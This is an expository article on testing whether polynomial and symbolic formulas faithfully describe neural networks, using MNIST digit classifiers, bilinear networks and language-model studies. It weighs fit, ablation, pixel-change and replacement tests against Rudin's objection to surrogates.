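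A unit that is nearly always active is almost linear, so even a linear polynomial fits it well. Units that respond only to rare patterns are much harder to approximate, and they may be the ones readers most want to understand.

### The quadratic case

A quadratic needs averages of the form E[φ(z)·xₖ·xₗ]. Splitting both pixels into a part that follows z and an independent remainder reduces these to one-dimensional integrals as well, and Belrose and Rigg prove that this works for products of any number of pixels. For the two-pixel unit, the best quadratic is

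−0.08 − 0.06(x₁ + x₂) + 0.28(x₁ + x₂)².

On the four black-and-white images, the best-fitting quadratic gives −0.08, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.92 instead of 0, 0, 0 and 1, for an R² of 0.93. The product x₁x₂ matches all four exactly, but the Gaussian assumption also includes greys and values below 0 or above 1, where the product fits worse than the quadratic.

A quadratic in the pixels of an MNIST image is hard to fit by least squares because it has 307,720 products of two pixels, counting squares. Least squares needs a table of the covariances between these products, which has about 95 billion entries. At four bytes per entry, the table takes up roughly 380 gigabytes, far more than the memory of the H100 graphics card that Belrose and Rigg mention. The time to solve the equations also grows with the sixth power of the number of pixels. Shrinking the images to 14 by 14 pixels would leave 19,306 products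 and a table of 1.5 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer could handle.

Belrose and Rigg kept the full resolution and avoided the table. If all pixels are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, almost every entry in the table is zero and the solution is immediate. It is the best quadratic for random static, not for digits, so they used it only as a starting point and then adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent on synthetic digits. The squared error has no false minima where gradient descent could get stuck, so the result should be close to the true least-squares quadratic. Because they used synthetic digits, the quadratic for MNIST comes partly from sampling and not from the weights alone.

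The synthetic digits come from a Gaussian mixture. A program picks a digit class at random, then samples from a Gaussian with the same pixel means and covariances as the real images of that class. The linear formulas extend to mixtures by averaging over the classes, but the covariance table no longer cancels, so a pixel that the unit ignores can get a nonzero coefficient if it varies together with pixels that the unit uses.

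### What the 95% means

The figure of over 95% given earlier for Belrose and Rigg's quadratics refers to the trained network's outputs before the softmax. The ten quadratics, one for each digit, have about 3.1 million coefficients in total, while a network with 128 hidden units has about 102,000 weights and biases, so the quadratics fail to compress such a network. Their value depends on whether a reader can learn something from the coefficients.

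Another limitation of the R² is that it was measured on synthetic images. Belrose and Rigg note that people find samples from a mixture fitted to MNIST hard to distinguish from real digits, but a network may be more sensitive to the differences. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that networks perform well on broadly similar synthetic data early in training but lose this ability later. A fully trained network may therefore behave differently on real digits, and the R² could be lower. Comparing the quadratic's outputs with the network's on the 10,000 real test images would give the R² for real digits.

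A quadratic can also reach a high R² on an untrained network. If a wide network has random weights, no biases and Gaussian inputs centred on zero, each hidden ReLU is active half the time, the errors in approximating the individual units are mostly unrelated, and the best quadratic for an output has an R² of about 0.97. An R² above 0.95 is therefore not evidence that training has produced a particularly simple function, though it does mean that the quadratic closely approximates the network's output on these inputs.

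Belrose and Rigg trained the network in batches of 64 images, saved copies of it along the way, and fitted linear and quadratic polynomials to each copy. The share of variance that the linear fit leaves unexplained starts to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 steps and keeps rising until about step 4,000. The share that the quadratic fit leaves unexplained stays nearly constant for most of this time. The rise begins about halfway through the first pass over the training images and ends after about four passes. Belrose and Rigg conclude that the network first learns a mostly linear function and then begins to use pairs of pixels.

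That interpretation fits other evidence. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, researchers altered images of one class so that their means and covariances matched those of another. Networks early in training classified the altered images as the other class. Belrose and Rigg also found that both polynomials fit better over the first few hundred training steps, as if the network were becoming simpler. This finding is less secure because the improvement disappears when they compare class probabilities instead of raw outputs.

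### Removing ten directions from the images

Belrose and Rigg also tested whether the network depends on the patterns in the linear fit. The fit has ten lists of 784 coefficients, one for each digit. Singular value decomposition turns these lists into ten perpendicular directions in pixel space, ordered by how strongly they affect the fit's outputs. Each direction is a pattern the size of an image. If u is a direction of length 1, subtracting (u·x)u from an image x removes all of that pattern from the image.

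With all ten directions removed, the linear fit gives the same outputs for every image, so its accuracy must fall to chance. The ReLU network still receives the other 774 dimensions and could stay above chance, but its accuracy on the test images falls at almost the same rate as that of the linear and quadratic fits. Removing four directions brings it below 50%, and removing all ten brings it to about chance, even though people can still read the digits.

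Belrose and Rigg take this as striking confirmation that the linear fit captures features that are causally important to the network. The test is better evidence than a high R² because it intervenes on the inputs, and the network clearly depends on these directions. But the directions may not be specific to this network. A linear formula fitted to the digit labels, without any network, would also pick out the patterns that distinguish an average 3 from an average 7, and nearly every digit classifier probably relies on those patterns.

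An older experiment makes this a serious possibility. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot et al., 2017) trained several classifiers to distinguish 3s from 7s. It then moved each test image a fixed distance towards the wrong digit, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Computing this direction requires only the images and their labels.

| Classifier | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on shifted images |
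|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a person can still easily recognize the correct digit. A similar shift on all ten digits left the linear classifier at 2% accuracy and the convolutional network at 66%. So a direction chosen without using a particular network can severely reduce that network's accuracy. The comparison with Belrose and Rigg is not exact, because they only remove evidence, whereas a shift adds evidence for the wrong digit.

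A decisive control would repeat the removal with directions from another source, such as a linear classifier fitted to the labels or the linear fit to a separately trained network. If removing these directions did just as much damage, the test would tell us something about handwritten digits but very little about this network. The polynomial would contain information specific to this network if removing the network's own directions did much more damage. Random directions are too weak a comparison, since removing ten out of 784 would hardly change an image.

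The images remain legible after the removal, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the removal destroys information any classifier would need. A related experiment also counts against it. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, altered photographs and house numbers so that every class had the same average image, then trained new networks on them. The networks learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, but the effect was moderate. On one version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, their measure of learning difficulty rose from 7.14 to 8.49 for ordinary networks. Much of the information about the classes evidently survived in other forms. On MNIST, a network retrained on images without the ten directions might also do well, in which case the original network's collapse would reflect what it had learned to use.

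The removal also sets each component to zero, which may be a value few real digits have. Setting it to its average over all images would alter the images less and make the network less likely to fail merely because they look strange.

### Turning a quadratic into pictures

Linear algebra offers a way to regroup a quadratic's coefficients so that a person can look at them. The quadratic part of a polynomial can be written as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric table with one row and one column per pixel. Every such table has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1, each with a number λᵢ, its eigenvalue, such that

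xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each eigenvector has one weight per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. The term λᵢ(vᵢ·x)² measures how strongly the input matches that image. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few images summarize the quadratic part.

The product of two pixels shows what the regrouping does:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

One eigenvector detects ink at both pixels and raises the value, while the other detects a difference between the pixels and lowers it. The best quadratic for the two-pixel ReLU, however, contains only (x₁ + x₂)², so it has a single eigenvector, proportional to the unit's weights. The same holds for every hidden unit if the inputs follow a single Gaussian. An output unit's quadratic then has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the network has hidden units.

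Because of the square, an eigenvector and its negative have the same effect. An image scores highly if it matches either the positive areas of the picture or the negative ones, but not if it matches both, because the two contributions cancel.

Belrose and Rigg show the linear coefficients and the top eigenvector for the digit 3 throughout training. The images start as noise and are easiest to interpret between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps. After that, the network begins to overfit and artefacts appear in the images.

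### Networks that are exactly quadratic

A bilinear layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, (w·x)(v·x), and has no other activation function, so its outputs are exactly quadratic and need no approximation. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained bilinear networks on MNIST and calculated the eigenvectors for each digit from the weights.

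Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two most important positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors are harder to interpret but generally match features of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained networks had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, so they probably depend much less on chance than the pixels chosen by an evolutionary search.

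The eigenvectors can also reveal behaviour that testing on ordinary images would miss. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors put large weights on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. Pearce and colleagues built a mask from this pattern, using only pixels that contain ink in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding the mask to digits caused misclassifications. Training with random noise on the inputs made the eigenvectors look more like digits and pen strokes.

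Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task where they knew in advance what the network should compute. The network had to answer "true" if an image closely resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. The task came from a public challenge to decipher an existing network, but the method does not work on that network's architecture, so they trained a bilinear network instead. It had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the handwritten 1, and two much smaller eigenvalues that seemed to reflect overfitting. The method clearly succeeded, but the task suited it, because a squared match is high for both an image and its negative.

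The method requires a special architecture, which is its main limitation for anyone with an ordinary classifier. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), which introduced the method, suggests converting existing networks by further training. Pearce and colleagues tried this on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually removing the activation function from its gated layers. After 400 million tokens of training, the loss was still about 0.05 higher than without the conversion. Even if the loss were the same, the polynomial would describe the converted network rather than the original.

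Some evidence suggests that the eigenvectors are not peculiar to bilinear layers. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) compares the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer with those of a similar layer that has an activation function, on MNIST and on images of clothing. The cosine similarity was at least 0.95 for the most important eigenvectors and never below 0.5. However, both layers multiply two weighted sums, so the result may not extend to plain ReLU networks. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead uses quadratic features to describe the internal representations of networks.

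### Reading a quadratic as a receptive field

Neuroscientists use quadratics to approximate how a brain cell responds to images, so they had already faced the same problem of interpreting them. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, developed tools for this and tested them on 50 simulated cells that responded to small patches of natural images. Several of their warnings also apply to digit classifiers.

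The linear part of the polynomial also affects which pattern raises the output most. Doubling the brightness of an image doubles the linear part but quadruples the quadratic part, so the best pattern is close to the list of linear coefficients for faint images and close to the top eigenvector for strong ones. Berkes and Wiskott therefore use both parts to calculate the best pattern for images of typical strength. In their simulated cells, the quadratic part mostly dominated. Most of the networks that Pearce and colleagues trained have no biases and hence no linear part, but Belrose and Rigg's polynomials do have one, so their eigenvectors alone could be misleading.

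Berkes and Wiskott also argue that even without a linear part, only the eigenvectors with the largest positive and largest negative eigenvalues can be read directly, as the patterns that raise and lower the output most. The others are better read as changes to those patterns. In one simulated cell, the top two eigenvectors were the same striped pattern with the stripes shifted, and their eigenvalues were 6.56 and 6.54. Any mixture of the two patterns with the same overall strength produces nearly the same output, so the cell responds to stripes of one orientation wherever the stripes fall. The two eigenvectors for the top stroke of a 5 may work similarly. If their eigenvalues are close, they describe one detector that tolerates small shifts of the stroke rather than two separate detectors.

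The decomposition into squares is not unique either. Rotating the positive squares among themselves, or the negative ones among themselves, does not change the output for any image. When Berkes and Wiskott applied random rotations of this kind to the striped cell, the patterns looked much less orderly, although the orientation of the stripes was still recognizable. Unless some eigenvalues are tied, the eigenvectors are the only version in which all the patterns are perpendicular. But a network need not build its output from perpendicular patterns, and pen strokes in real digits overlap. Pearce and colleagues also warn that an eigenvector may combine several unrelated features, so the pictures drawn from a polynomial can remain open to interpretation even when the polynomial describes the network exactly.

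## Testing whether a formula reflects the network's computation

Belrose and Rigg's quadratics account for over 95% of the variance in a digit network's outputs, and Rowland's ten-term polynomial for at most 64%. Both figures measure fidelity, and even a perfect score would leave open whether a formula depends on the right pixels. The studies covered so far checked their formulas in very different ways:

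| Study | What the formulas match | Inputs | Most demanding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowland | Output of a digit network | MNIST | Correlation with the network |
| Luo and colleagues (SRNet) | Values of every layer | Data from known functions, tabular data | Same class as the network on new points |
| Wetzel | Gradient directions of an output unit | Synthetic data with two to six inputs | Comparison with the known formula |
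| Morala and colleagues (NN2Poly) | Taylor series of the network | Simulated and tabular data | Same class as the network on test data |
| Tan and colleagues (SymTorch) | Outputs of one module | Simulated physics, text | Formulas put in place of the module |
| Belrose and Rigg | Outputs of a digit network | Synthetic digits | Network's response to altered real digits |

No study in the table tests a readable formula for a digit unit by changing the images. Only two of the studies used digits. Rowland's polynomial is short enough to read, but the only evidence for it is a correlation. Belrose and Rigg altered the images and measured the network's response, but their quadratics are far too long to read.

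Suppose a network has 128 hidden ReLU units and ten output units, and the target is the pre-activation of the output unit for the digit 9. An evolutionary search on 50,000 training images produces a Pareto front of polynomials. One polynomial, with ten terms over eight pixels, is then chosen from the front using the other 10,000 training images. The 10,000 test images are not used in either step, because choosing the polynomial by its test score would inflate that score. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

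### Fit, labels and repeated searches

The easiest test is to compute R² without rescaling the polynomial, first on all the test images together and then separately on the roughly 1,000 images of each digit. This test would reveal a polynomial that fits only the images used in the search, or one that has the wrong scale. The separate scores would show whether the polynomial tracks differences among the 9s. But a polynomial that uses the wrong one of two neighbouring pixels with similar values would still pass, because those values are just as similar in the test images.

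Comparing the polynomial with one fitted to the labels shows whether it captures anything specific to the network. The second polynomial comes from the same search, with the same limits on length, but its target is 1 for every 9 and 0 for every other digit. Because the two polynomials have different scales, they are compared by their squared correlations with the unit. If the polynomial fitted to the unit reaches 0.64 and the one fitted to the labels reaches 0.62, nearly everything the first captures could be true of 9s in general. The most informative images are those where the unit's output conflicts with the label. A network with 98% accuracy misclassifies only about 200 test images, and few of those involve a 9, so it helps to include images that the network classifies with low confidence.

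Comparing the polynomial with a second network, trained from different random starting weights, is a stricter test. If the polynomial correlates as well with the second network's "9" unit as with the first's, it probably captures only what the two networks have in common. With 10,000 images, a correlation near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.004, so a small difference would be detectable. A polynomial can correlate better with the first network and still use the wrong pixels, because it may include a pixel whose values correlate with those of a pixel that only the first network uses.

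Repeating the search shows how much of the polynomial is due to chance. One could run it 20 times with different seeds, each time on a different random half of the images, and compare the polynomials' values on the test images, because polynomials that look different can have almost the same values. Two polynomials that each have a correlation of 0.8 with the unit can have a correlation of only 0.28 with each other, or 0.64 if their errors are uncorrelated. A map of the chosen pixels would show whether the runs at least select the same areas. Repetition would not catch an error that every run makes. For example, if one pixel's value predicts its neighbours' values especially well, every search will tend to choose that pixel, regardless of which of them the network uses.

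Repeated searches on the same network's predictions can produce very different formulas. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, and used PySR to find a formula for those predictions from the two masses m₁ and m₂ and the distance r. They ran PySR on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and got five unrelated formulas. Two of these, cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and cos(cos(e^(m₂))), each depend on only one mass. None was Newton's law, in which the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². As a control, they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR found Newton's law in all five samples,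 so the search can find a short law when the predictions follow one.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples are random draws from the predictions of one trained network, which is a single fixed function. The disagreement between the five formulas is better evidence that none of them describes that function. The transformer also receives a planet's whole trajectory, so its predictions may not be a function of the two masses and the distance, and PySR would return a formula even if they weren't.

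The formulas probably also fit badly. The simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if the formulas use solar masses, one of the two quoted above is nearly constant, whether m₁ or m₂ is the planet's mass. Vafa and colleagues give no R² for the formulas, so the experiment is evidence that a search can be unstable, but not that a well-fitting formula can mislead. A reader who saw the result of only one run would still not have noticed the instability.

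### Images unlike the training images

A harder test measures the fit on images that differ from MNIST. The set could include test digits moved by two pixels, rotated by 15 degrees or drawn with thicker strokes, as well as inverted digits, handwritten letters and digits with random noise. The network need not classify these images correctly, because a faithful polynomial should match the unit even when the network is wrong. Each group needs both a mean squared error and an R², because the R² can be strongly negative despite a small error if the unit hardly varies within the group.

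Different changes to the images expose different errors in the formula. Moving the whole image leaves neighbouring pixels as similar as before, so a polynomial that uses a neighbour of the correct pixel would still pass. Adding independent noise to every pixel exposes this error because it makes neighbouring pixels less similar. In the earlier example, two pixels are identical, the unit is twice the left one, and the formula is twice the right one. Noise with a third of the pixels' variance lowers the formula's R² from 1 to 0.5. Inverting the digits would expose terms that become very large when there is ink where MNIST images have none.

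*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) shows how a surrogate can match a network on familiar inputs but fail to match it on new ones. The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The task was to predict the type of a closing bracket whose opening bracket came at least ten positions earlier. The transformers did this perfectly for familiar patterns of nesting and almost perfectly for new ones. The researchers then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier bracket the second layer draws on, keeping only the few directions in which those vectors vary most.

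With four directions left, the simplified transformer made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar patterns, but their predictions differed considerably on new ones. The simplification had kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that mattered mainly for the new patterns. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

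A simplified model can also do better than the original. In another version, Friedman and colleagues made the second layer draw on only one earlier bracket at a time. This version closely matched the original on familiar patterns and on new patterns of the usual depth, but it did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than any in the training data, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplification that matches the original on one kind of unusual input may therefore differ from it on another.

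The same researchers found smaller gaps in transformers trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages, but not on more deeply nested Java. The largest gaps came from a component that seems to copy names from earlier in the code. Simplifying this component lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages.

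These experiments used simplified networks, not formulas, and changed one component at a time in fairly small models. But the explanation that Friedman and colleagues suggest also applies to polynomials. A simplification chosen to preserve most of the variance keeps the strong features and drops the weak ones, even if the weak ones matter on unusual inputs. A search that maximises R² with only ten terms does the same. Including unusual images in the search might narrow the gap, but the search would still drop a feature that adds little variance even on those images.

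### Gradients and changes to chosen pixels

Gradients measure how the unit responds to each pixel separately, so they can expose a wrong pixel without any artificial images. One can compute the unit's gradient at every test image, sum it over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, do the same for the polynomial, and take the cosine between the two lists of 49 numbers. If the unit's gradient is spread evenly over the blocks, a polynomial in eight pixels can reach a cosine of at most √(8/49), or 0.40. A second cosine, computed only over the blocks containing those eight pixels, helps explain a low score. If it is also low, the polynomial has the wrong signs or proportions for the areas it uses. If only the whole-image cosine is low, the polynomial omits other areas that affect the unit.

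This test would detect an omission like the one in Wetzel's experiment 7, where a formula contained only one of two equally predictive features. It would miss errors in how a formula handles large changes to the input, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small ones. It also could not show whether the two-pixel units discussed earlier respond only to both pixels together or to either one.

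Changing chosen pixels tests exactly what a reader would take from the polynomial. In the earlier example p = 0.5a − 1.5b² + 2ac, the last term means that ink at a and ink at c reinforce each other. To check this, one makes four versions of each of 1,000 test images, with ink at both places, only at a, only at c, and at neither. The quantity of interest is

unit(both) − unit(only a) − unit(only c) + unit(neither).

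The polynomial predicts 2 for every image, and any formula without products predicts 0. In the two-pixel ReLU example, this test would have revealed the linear formula's error despite its correlation of 0.82, because the formula predicts 0 and the true value is 1.

A single pixel has little effect on most digit networks, so it would be better to change patches of 3 by 3 pixels around pixels a and c. The experiment should measure how well the polynomial's predicted changes match the actual ones in both sign and size. It should also change patches that contain none of the polynomial's pixels. The polynomial predicts that these changes have no effect, so if they change the unit's output as much as the others do, the polynomial omits much of what the unit depends on.

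Belrose and Rigg ran a test of this kind when they removed ten directions from the images, but they did not compare the results with those from removing directions obtained from another source. The main risk is that the altered images look so strange that the test shows only how the network handles strange images. Small, plausible changes, such as adding the short stroke that closes the top of a 4, reduce this risk. A polynomial could still pass the test for every change someone tried and fail for another.

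### Replacing the unit

The last test replaces the unit with the polynomial and runs the network. For the "9" unit, this means comparing the polynomial's value with the other nine output values and counting how often the network's answer changes. One of 128 hidden units may matter so little that almost any formula could replace it, so the test of a hidden unit should also include a version in which the unit always returns its average value. If that version changes 2% of the answers and the polynomial changes 1.5%, the polynomial does only a quarter less damage than the average value. By a similar measure, SymTorch's replacement of a single layer did about a fifth less damage than removing the layer.

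Replacing the unit with the polynomial catches errors that are small on average but change the network's answer, such as errors on images that could be a 4 or a 9. On ordinary test images, however, replacement is only another measure of fit, because a polynomial that uses the wrong pixel still passes if it gives the right value on each image. Replacement is the strongest test only if the network also runs on the shifted images and the images with changed pixels.

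McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, combined replacement with targeted changes and got much more encouraging results than Friedman or Vafa and their colleagues. They wanted to know how a network stores an ordered list, such as the letters Q, M and Z, in one long list of numbers called a vector. Their hypothesis was that each letter has a vector f, each position has a vector r, and the network stores

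W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + f₃⊗r₃) + b,

where ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b rescale and shift the result. They learned f, r, W and b by fitting this equation to the network's own vectors.

In ten networks trained to reverse lists of letters, researchers replaced the whole part that reads the list with an equation. When the equation described each position by counting from both ends, the rest of the network still produced the correct reversed list at least 99.98% of the time. The replacement worked poorly when the equation counted only from the left, even though that would be a reasonable way to store a list. It also failed when the equation ignored order, so the method does not succeed with every form of equation.

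McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They replaced the vectors for the task's input in all 25 layers, and accuracy fell by at most 2.36%. They also edited parts of the vectors. In −2 + 3 × (−4), for example, they subtracted the equation's contribution for the 3 and added the one for an 8. The model should then answer −34 instead of −14, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. In most cases, the equation also worked for words in positions where they had not appeared during fitting.

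The edits are strong evidence that the model uses the structure in the equation, but two features of the study limit what it implies for polynomials in pixels. First, the inputs were words, numbers and letters, which come in natural parts, unlike pixels, and the researchers specified in advance what counted as a position. Second, the equation looks short when written out, but its vectors contain a great many learned numbers.

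Most of the scores also measure correct answers rather than agreement with the original network, and the equation can be cleaner than the network. In one experiment, a separately trained program correctly reconstructed complex sentences 71% of the time from vectors in the middle layer of GPT-OSS and 96% of the time from the equation's vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model follows the structure imperfectly and that the equation removes the noise. That is plausible, but the difference is an error in the equation if the aim is to describe the network as it is.

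### The same values by different steps

The functional claim about a unit's formula is that it gives the same values as the unit, while the mechanistic claim is that the network computes those values through the same steps as the formula. Wetzel draws this distinction and presents gradient matching as a functional method. All the tests described so far for the "9" unit are also functional, because they change only the image or the unit's final value.

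Even a polynomial that equals the unit on every possible input says nothing about the steps. Consider two small networks whose hidden units square their pre-activations. One computes

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

with two hidden units, and the other computes

½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂²

with three. Both expressions equal x₁x₂. The two networks have the same values and gradients everywhere and respond identically to every change in the pixels, and x₁x₂ could replace either of them without any error. Neither network multiplies x₁ by x₂ directly.

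Switching off a hidden unit can distinguish the two networks. If both pixels are black and the output of the unit that squares x₁ + x₂ is set to 0, the first network outputs 0 and the second outputs −1. A mechanistic claim needs tests like this, which measure or change intermediate values. The polynomial doesn't show which intermediate values to look for, because expanding or factoring it changes the apparent steps but not the function.

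This also happens in trained networks. In one experiment, a network with four hidden layers learned to evaluate cubic polynomials in x. Its inputs were x and two coefficients, including a, the coefficient of x². Its error within the training range was close to zero, so the experimenter knew an accurate polynomial for the output from the start, but he still had to look inside the network to find out how it worked. He decomposed the values in the last hidden layer into 64 features, nine of which depended on roughly x + 0.3a.

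That is close to x + a/3, the substitution that begins Cardano's sixteenth-century method for solving cubics. The task doesn't require this substitution, because evaluating a cubic takes only multiplication and addition. If the network used these features as Cardano used his substitution, strengthening them should have moved the curve sideways, but it stretched the curve vertically. The resemblance may therefore be a coincidence, and what the features do is still unknown.

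Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, built networks whose steps they knew in advance. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that first sort the list and two that count to detect duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Accuracy could not show which procedure a network followed, because all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, but comparing the networks' internal values could. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average against each other and 0.01 against the counting procedures.

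Networks can also differ in this way without anyone designing them to. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) followed up the planetary study by training transformers on simulated orbits with different amounts of history. A transformer that received the last 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse, whose measurements could be read from the network's internal values with an R² of about 0.998. One that received only two positions encoded the gravitational force instead, with an R² of about 0.999. Each network reached only about 0.9 for the other quantity. Both predict orbits, but the one with the longer history is more accurate. Someone who fitted a formula to the predicted positions could not tell from it which quantity the network had computed. However, a high R² shows only that a network contains a quantity, not that the network uses it.

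Liu and colleagues also suggest why the earlier transformer did not learn Newton's law. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and never fully learned which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. A formula for its force predictions could not have revealed that cause.

Formulas for intermediate values come closer to describing a mechanism. NN2Poly gives a polynomial for every hidden unit and SRNet a formula for every layer, and each could be tested by changing its inputs. But these formulas describe the steps only at a chosen level of detail. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that a procedure can be matched to more than one set of network parts, and vice versa. So several explanations may fit even when all the internal values are known.

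### Rudin's objection

Some researchers think that explaining networks with surrogates is a mistake. The best-known case for this view is Cynthia Rudin's 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argues that a surrogate must be wrong for some inputs, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the original model and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so a person who faces a decision about bail or medical treatment cannot rely on it. Rudin recommends training a model that people can understand from the start, and argues that when the data have meaningful variables, this often sacrifices little or no accuracy.

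An approximation with a known error can still guide predictions and interventions. Suppose a polynomial predicts that adding ink in one area lowers the "9" unit's output by 3, and tests on 1,000 images show that such predictions are typically off by 0.5. The polynomial is never exactly right, but it is useful to someone who wants to know why the network confuses 4s with 9s. The edits to GPT-OSS worked nine times out of ten on average, which is enough to show that the equation captures something the model uses, but not enough for a decision about a particular person's bail.

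Rudin's argument is also weaker when the original network is available. A reader can then compute the values of the unit and the polynomial for a given image and see how far apart they are. Comparing these values is not enough, because the polynomial may match the unit on that image but depend on the pixels in a different way. The reader can also change pixels in the image and compare how the two respond. These checks show when to ignore the polynomial, though they don't make it correct.

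Rudin's advice seems sound for someone who is free to choose the model, but it is hard to follow for images. *SymbolNet*'s directly trained formulas were already long at an accuracy well below that of ordinary networks. The bilinear networks of Pearce and colleagues are a better compromise, because a reader can examine them as pictures. Neither approach helps someone who has to understand a classifier already in use. That person needs a surrogate whose error has been measured on the images and changes that matter to them. Rowland's polynomial has only a single correlation, so it does not yet meet that need.
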